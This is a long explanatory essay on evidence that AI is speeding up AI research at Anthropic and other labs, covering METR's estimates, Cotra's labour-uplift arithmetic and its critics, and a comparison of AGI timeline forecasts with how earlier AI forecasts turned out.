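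When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, but in either case 1.4 is probably a better guide to the industry as a whole.

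METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, though it thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

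Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid revealing information that could help other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out how strong the loop is. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

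METR's independence still gives its findings some weight. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund it. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

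The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Progress counts as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

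### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast.

The first step separates algorithms from computing power. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Call the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency a and that of training compute c. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve k times as fast as before, where

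k × a + c = 2 × (a + c), so k = 2 + c/a

If algorithms had been improving as fast as compute was growing, k is 3. If they had been improving twice as fast, k is 2.5. Cotra estimates k at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates people's work from experiments. Cotra assumes that the speed of algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour L and computing power for experiments X, in a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

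speed of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × X^0.5

With X unchanged, labour (L) must increase by a factor of k² to make algorithms improve k times as fast. Making them improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that before AI helped, the company needed 40% more research input each year to keep progress steady. After six months with k at 2.5, it has made 15 months' worth of algorithmic progress, nine months more than it otherwise would have. It therefore needs 1.4^0.75 ≈ 1.29 times as much input as the second step implied. If labour alone has to make up the difference, the factor is 1.29², or about 1.66, and the required uplift rises from 6.25 to about 10. After a full year at that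 pace, the required uplift would be about 17.

Cotra's own estimate is also about 10, though she calls it very uncertain. At that figure, researchers would work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This would help far more than giving each of them nine colleagues, because ten people have to divide the work and explain things to one another.

### How much the answer depends on its assumptions

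METR's range for overall progress is wide, and it widens with each step of the argument. The following table assumes that algorithmic progress and compute previously grew at the same rate. It ignores diminishing returns and attributes the whole acceleration to AI.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
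| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The low end of METR's range would therefore imply that AI makes researchers two to three times as fast, which would be impressive but not especially surprising in 2026. The high end would imply a much more surprising speedup. If only 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, the 7.8 in the middle row falls to about 6.

Cotra's first step also assumes that points on a benchmark index track effective compute as before, which may not be true. If Anthropic has found training methods that particularly improve scores on well-specified tasks, the index will rise faster than effective compute. METR says that the link between its figures and real-world ability is uncertain, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

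The equal weights in the second step are a convenient guess. With k at 2.5, they imply an uplift of 6.3. A weight of 0.55 for labour reduces the uplift to 5.3, while a weight of 0.3, which would suit a company very short of computing power, raises it to 21. The uplift rises as labour's weight falls because AI must then have supplied more labour to explain the same acceleration. If compute is the bottleneck, it may be more plausible that the acceleration, or AI's part in it, has been overestimated than that the uplift is 21.

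Cotra also assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) disagrees in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers faster, they produce more ideas worth testing, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

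If Tadepalli is right, the required uplift is also much smaller. Labour and experimental compute would each need to increase by a factor of only 2.5 for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, whereas labour alone would need to increase by a factor of 6.3. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether Tadepalli is right, because a company can hold the growth of its training runs steady while spending more on experiments. But chips are expensive and take a long time to obtain, so Anthropic may not have been able to expand its experiments as much as it wanted. And if it bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI is still indirectly responsible for part of the effect.

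### Other evidence on labour uplift

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models, but this is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR had good reason to be wary, since experienced programmers in its own 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower.

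In April, Anthropic estimated that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. These details are especially important because an employee who produces four times as much code may not do research four times as fast, and even making research labour four times as fast doesn't quadruple overall progress.

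Experiments are more reliable than surveys, though so far they are small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

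That is a large gain between two models released a few months apart. But the pilot didn't include people working without AI, so it can't show the total uplift. If Fable 5's total uplift on this task were 10, Opus 4.6's would be about 5.6, which is more than the gain Redwood Research doubted for the stronger Mythos. Anthropic's staff have newer models than Fable 5, which could account for some of the difference. The task also suits AI well, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

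### Who does the work now

Anthropic also sorts its research and development tasks by how much of each is automated, and reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. Suppose this is a share of working time and Claude's part now takes people no time. If the other 74% took as long as before, research labour would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To reach an uplift of 10, the remaining work would have to go 7.4 times as fast, with people still in charge. That speedup may be possible in programming, but it is hard to believe for discussing results or choosing a research direction.

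The share is rising, however. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His calculation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth may take much longer than he projects. Until it is automated, the people doing that work will slow the whole process.

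METR's more direct observations also show that AI does a great deal of research work but can't take it over. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that AI might soon, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that it couldn't yet. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

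In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first of these goals (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month (Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

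Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is easy to believe given METR's findings on week-long tasks. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents are speeding up experiments across OpenAI's research teams. But OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The definition also leaves out the hardest part of the next goal, because a researcher has to work out which tasks are worth defining. Meeting the first deadline is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

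### Google's steadier record

Google DeepMind's account of its own progress is the main evidence against a strong loop. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

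The gap between Google's agents and Anthropic's is too small to easily explain the contrast by itself. Some of it may come from measurement. METR's own estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, and an acceleration of that size could be hard to detect in one company's index. Google's report also shows why the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of the loop, since automating programming doesn't help a company much if programming was never what held it back.

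At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true if the effect became noticeable only with the models Google released between them, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives with building AI. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. But it covers Google's progress only up to October, and if recursive self-improvement is real, those measurements will go out of date quickly.

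### Scarce compute and weak research taste

Even very capable AI researchers would need chips for their experiments, which the simple loop at the start of this section left out. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the company has a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last, whereas in the simple loop it took 79% as long. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, so the real threshold for r is probably between 1 and 2. Companies also keep buying chips, but they can't double their supply every few months.

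Cotra's formula may still overstate the effect of labour, because it sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. Under the formula, a hundred times as much labour always produces ten times the progress, however few chips there are. In practice, some experiments take time to run. If a project spends half its time waiting for results, even researchers who think infinitely fast can only halve the time it takes.

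Better research taste is one way around this limit. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and four of them usually produce useful results. A researcher who can choose experiments so that eight are useful doubles progress without more chips. That is why the AI Futures Model treats taste separately from coding, and why an SAR would matter much more than an AC.

Current models seem to have fairly poor research taste. Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and the best training method that agents invented for Epoch AI achieved only 15% of the improvement from one invented by humans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar evidence from Anthropic's safety report, which describes a trial in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology research problems. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said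 they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But it had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing research.

Agents' poor judgment about which ideas to pursue does less to limit how much they can speed up AI research while people can make those choices for them. A researcher can reject nine of an agent's ten ideas and still benefit from the tenth, particularly if the agent can test all ten cheaply. But reviewing ideas takes the researcher's time and becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more of them. At some point, AI would have to judge its own ideas well for the acceleration to continue.

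### The AI Futures Project's new dates

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a gain equal to about 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. Even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November.

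All of them now think that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several methods contributed to these forecasts:

| Method | When it predicts an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |
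| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. All of them depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic, so an error in either would affect several at once. The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure.

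The early date of February 2027 also depends on a questionable assumption about research taste. In the median run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what METR, Epoch AI and Anthropic's biologists have seen. Perhaps models have better taste in Anthropic's everyday research than in these tests, since colleagues can give them more context. Otherwise, either the acceleration must come mainly from faster coding and more experiments, which would run into the chip shortage sooner, or some of it must have causes other than AI.

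When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and an uncertain measurement then suggests that it has happened, the measurement may well be wrong too. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and 1.3 times is also the lowest overall acceleration that would not surprise METR. However, about six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 times. It is reasonable to move forecasts of an SAR earlier in response, but 2027 seems too early for a central estimate while models remain much worse at choosing experiments than at running them.

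## When AGI is forecast to arrive, and how earlier forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is among the earliest. Other forecasters put AGI in the 2030s, around 2050 or even after 2100, and some of these dates are answers to quite different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them responded in October 2023. The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. Longterm Wiki includes Metaculus's figures for AGI.

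Three people gave dates for AGI this autumn. The Free Press Journal reported Demis Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and Digg reported Shane Legg's in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave his in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date asked | Forecast |
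|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (other participants) | machines can fully automate every occupation | October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own criteria | not stated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| LEAP experts | AI outdoes 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | median 2050 |
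| LEAP superforecasters | the same | April–May 2026 | median 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | November 2026 | probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically do | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
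| Ege Erdil | full automation | November 2026 | median 2040 |

LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI assumes that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts gave this a median probability of 80%. Under the same assumption, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

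An expert who gave all the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the figure for the second part would be 62.5%, halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. These estimates are approximate because the median answers to the two parts may come from different people.

### Tasks, occupations and definitions

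Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI has to match ordinary people. LEAP's definition requires an AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful, non-physical tasks in each occupation, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI could meet Legg's standard at the end of 2027 and still need years to meet LEAP's.

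But most of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions. TED-AI has to beat top experts, a higher standard of quality than LEAP's, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about two decades earlier. Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding as Legg's, and his date is almost as early.

In the AI Impacts survey, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to automate every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had produced the same pattern.

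Perhaps people picture something neat, like translating a page, when they read "task", and a nurse dealing with a frightened patient when they read "occupation". Anyone who quotes only the 2047 date for tasks or only the 2116 date for occupations leaves out a very different answer to nearly the same question. The answers also change between surveys. In the 2022 survey, the date for tasks was 13 years later.

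Turning thousands of answers into one date involves further choices. Each researcher gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 1%. The mean is 34% but the median is 10%, so the method of combining the curves can move the final date by many years.

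Adamczewski also gave the two questions equal weight. On that basis, the median researcher thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of researchers' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. That range is probably the survey's most useful result, because it shows how little agreement a date like 2047 reflects.

### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can review scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform every freelance programmer and do years of research in months or days.

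The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. It first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained why this was an error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The share of the vote an expert predicts for a scenario doesn't show how likely they think that scenario is. Suppose one expert is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 30%, but the first sees no chance of "rapid" winning a majority and the second sees a 30% chance.

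The institute accepted the criticism. According to *Introducing LEAP*, its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what the panel will agree on, but it avoids this mistake by asking for a probability. It may still produce later dates than a direct question would, because most of the panel has to be convinced that AGI exists, and people already disagree about GPT-6 Astra.

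Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too fast. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, yet LEAP's slowest scenario already included robots that could unload dishwashers. One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. The author also said that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions covered more extreme outcomes.

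That reply works if people read the question carefully. But people also take a list of options as a sign of what is normal, and a list that starts with robots doing housework may push their answers towards faster progress. The scenario also combines two abilities that have since advanced at very different speeds. Agents can now finish much longer programming jobs, while household robots remain unreliable.

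### What forecasters assume about the pace

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still get very different dates from the same evidence. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was growing by 15 points a year. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, so this example assumes it is either 60 or 120 points above today's best. The time needed to reach either score depends on whether growth falls to half its current rate, stays the same, or becomes 50% faster every year because AI is helping with AI research.

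| Points still needed | 7.5 points a year | 15 points a year | 15 points in the first year, then 50% faster each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |
| 120 | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Counting from December 2026, these assumptions give dates from 2029 to 2042. If progress accelerates, the date also depends less on how AGI is defined. Doubling the number of points needed adds eight years at the slow rate but only about 16 months if progress keeps accelerating. This is one reason the AI Futures Project expects an SAR and TED-AI to arrive so close together, even though TED-AI is much more demanding.

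Some forecasters would reject the whole table because benchmark scores may be a poor measure of whether AI can do a job. Epoch AI explains that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree largely about what benchmarks mean. Someone who doubts the benchmarks can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades. If Erdil's doubts are right, a model could gain 60 points and still be far from full automation.

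A forecast may also leave out the possibility that people deliberately slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that its dates allowed for such delays, but some of its forecasters assumed there wouldn't be any. Since August, the project has based all its dates on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of TED-AI before 2029 if development continues at full speed, but only a 10% chance if governments impose a strict slowdown. If the chance of such a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. The forecaster could then say that TED-AI is likely before 2029 "if nothing slows it down" but slightly less likely than not overall. LEAP's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so its forecast date should account for regulation and companies' decisions to hold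 models back.

### The most likely year and the median

A single date also hides the shape of a forecast. AGI can't arrive in the past, but it could take a very long time, so most forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Here is an invented forecast made at the start of 2025:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 9% | 11% |
| 2027 | 17% | 28% |
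| 2028 | 13% | 41% |
| 2029 | 10% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 88% |
| later or never | 12% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but sees a 72% chance that it will come later or not at all. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance of arrival, is near the end of 2029.

The middle half of this forecast, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, runs from late 2027 to the end of 2035. The 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from near the end of 2026 to some time after 2050. The forecast has no average date because it includes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

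Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for the arrival of AGI in *AI 2027* because they considered it the most likely year. Their medians were later, as they explained in a note added that November. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been "annoying". Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

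Many readers missed the difference between the most likely year and the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers, including The Guardian, for comparing the old most likely year with a new median and reporting a long delay. Someone making the same comparison with the invented forecast would conclude that the forecast date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2029, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

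The team's medians did change, though. For these two forecasters, AGI means roughly TED-AI:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

These forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the spring of 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November they moved them much earlier again. Other forecasters also reacted to the autumn's evidence. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

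Lifland's median forecast moved four years later in nine months, then several years earlier in the next ten months. It is good that forecasters respond to evidence, but the forecasts for 2027 could easily move again, particularly since they depend so heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts fared

AGI forecasts can't be scored until AGI arrives, but many of the people who made them have also made shorter-term forecasts whose results are already known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of several other groups. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Revenue in the table is annualised, meaning the current rate of sales expressed as a yearly total.

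| What people forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
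| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | about 2054 | 2026 |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | it may happen | missed |

The mathematical forecast was the furthest off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved two of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in the autumn of 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,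 predicted such a result, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The time-horizon forecast went out of date almost immediately. LEAP's panel answered between April 20 and May 11. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, but on May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes short of the experts' median. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October considered that on track.

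An earlier LEAP survey had a similar problem with difficult programming tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But the hard part had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and one lucky solution would have added almost seven percentage points.

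The AI Digest forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Besides getting FrontierMath almost exactly right, they expected 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which the best score was 1.13. They underestimated progress in cybersecurity, expecting 62% when the best model scored 82%, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, expecting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. They were not typical forecasters, as AI Digest had recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030.

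Epoch AI found that, within this group, people who expected such an AI after 2030 made slightly better forecasts than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was too small to mean much. A year's benchmark results therefore can't settle the disagreement between someone like Lifland and someone like Erdil, who may expect similar scores.

Altman's forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. At the start of 2025, he wrote that the first agents may join the workforce that year and change how much companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. Altman hedged his prediction, but the verdict seems fair, since the best agent in October 2025 completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

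By September 2026, the website had judged five forecasts and marked only one correct. That forecast was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Among the incorrect ones was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

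Todd agrees that leaders of AI companies were too optimistic but thinks the error was small. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That assumption is questionable because the ratio comes from short forecasts about products and abilities that were already close.

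How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends heavily on which measures are counted. In August, the *AI 2027* team estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd considers one of the best forecasting records. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objected to an earlier score of 65% because it relied mostly on measures such as benchmarks and data centres. AI's effect on the speed of software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply on the same site noted that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November, the team thought that AI's effect on research was also five months ahead of it. This effect seems unlikely to have gone from far behind to well ahead so quickly, so at least one of the estimates was probably wrong.

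### Why forecasts of ability were too slow

A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so a single low forecast doesn't indicate a mistake. Nearly all of these forecasts were too low, but they aren't independent, because better models raise mathematics and programming scores, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue at the same time. Most of the misses therefore reflect the same error of underestimating how fast the models would improve.

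Todd gives two reasons for his own part in it. The first is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. His choice was reasonable given what he knew.

His second reason is a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model gets 2% on a new test, and the odds of a correct answer double every three months:

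| Months later | Score if the odds keep doubling | Score if it rises 2 points every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 8% | 6% |
| 12 | 25% | 10% |
| 18 | 57% | 14% |
| 24 | 84% | 18% |

After three months, the two forecasts are identical. After two years, someone who kept adding two points would forecast a score 66 points too low, even though the model had improved at a constant rate. This probably explains much of why experts so often underestimate progress on new benchmarks, which are hardest to extrapolate when scores are close to zero. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

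Revenue surprised forecasters in the AI Digest survey partly because the survey's starting figure, $4.7 billion, was several months old. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

LEAP's experts have revised their views only slightly since these surprises. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, using a ten-level scale on which level 8 is "the technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before AI solved the Millennium problems, so their next ratings may shift further.

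This record is a good reason to think that LEAP's forecast of 2050 is too late. The panel's short-term forecasts of what AI can do have repeatedly been too low, and an error in the assumed rate of progress grows with the length of the forecast. But LEAP's definition of AGI also requires AI to do every kind of desk job well and at an acceptable price, and forecasts of AI's effects on work have a very different record.

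### Why the economy has changed so little

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or total output by now. According to Todd, most underestimated how much AI would be used, expecting it to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%. If AI saved a quarter of the time on each of those tasks, it would save about 1.4% of all working time, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity if spread over a few years.

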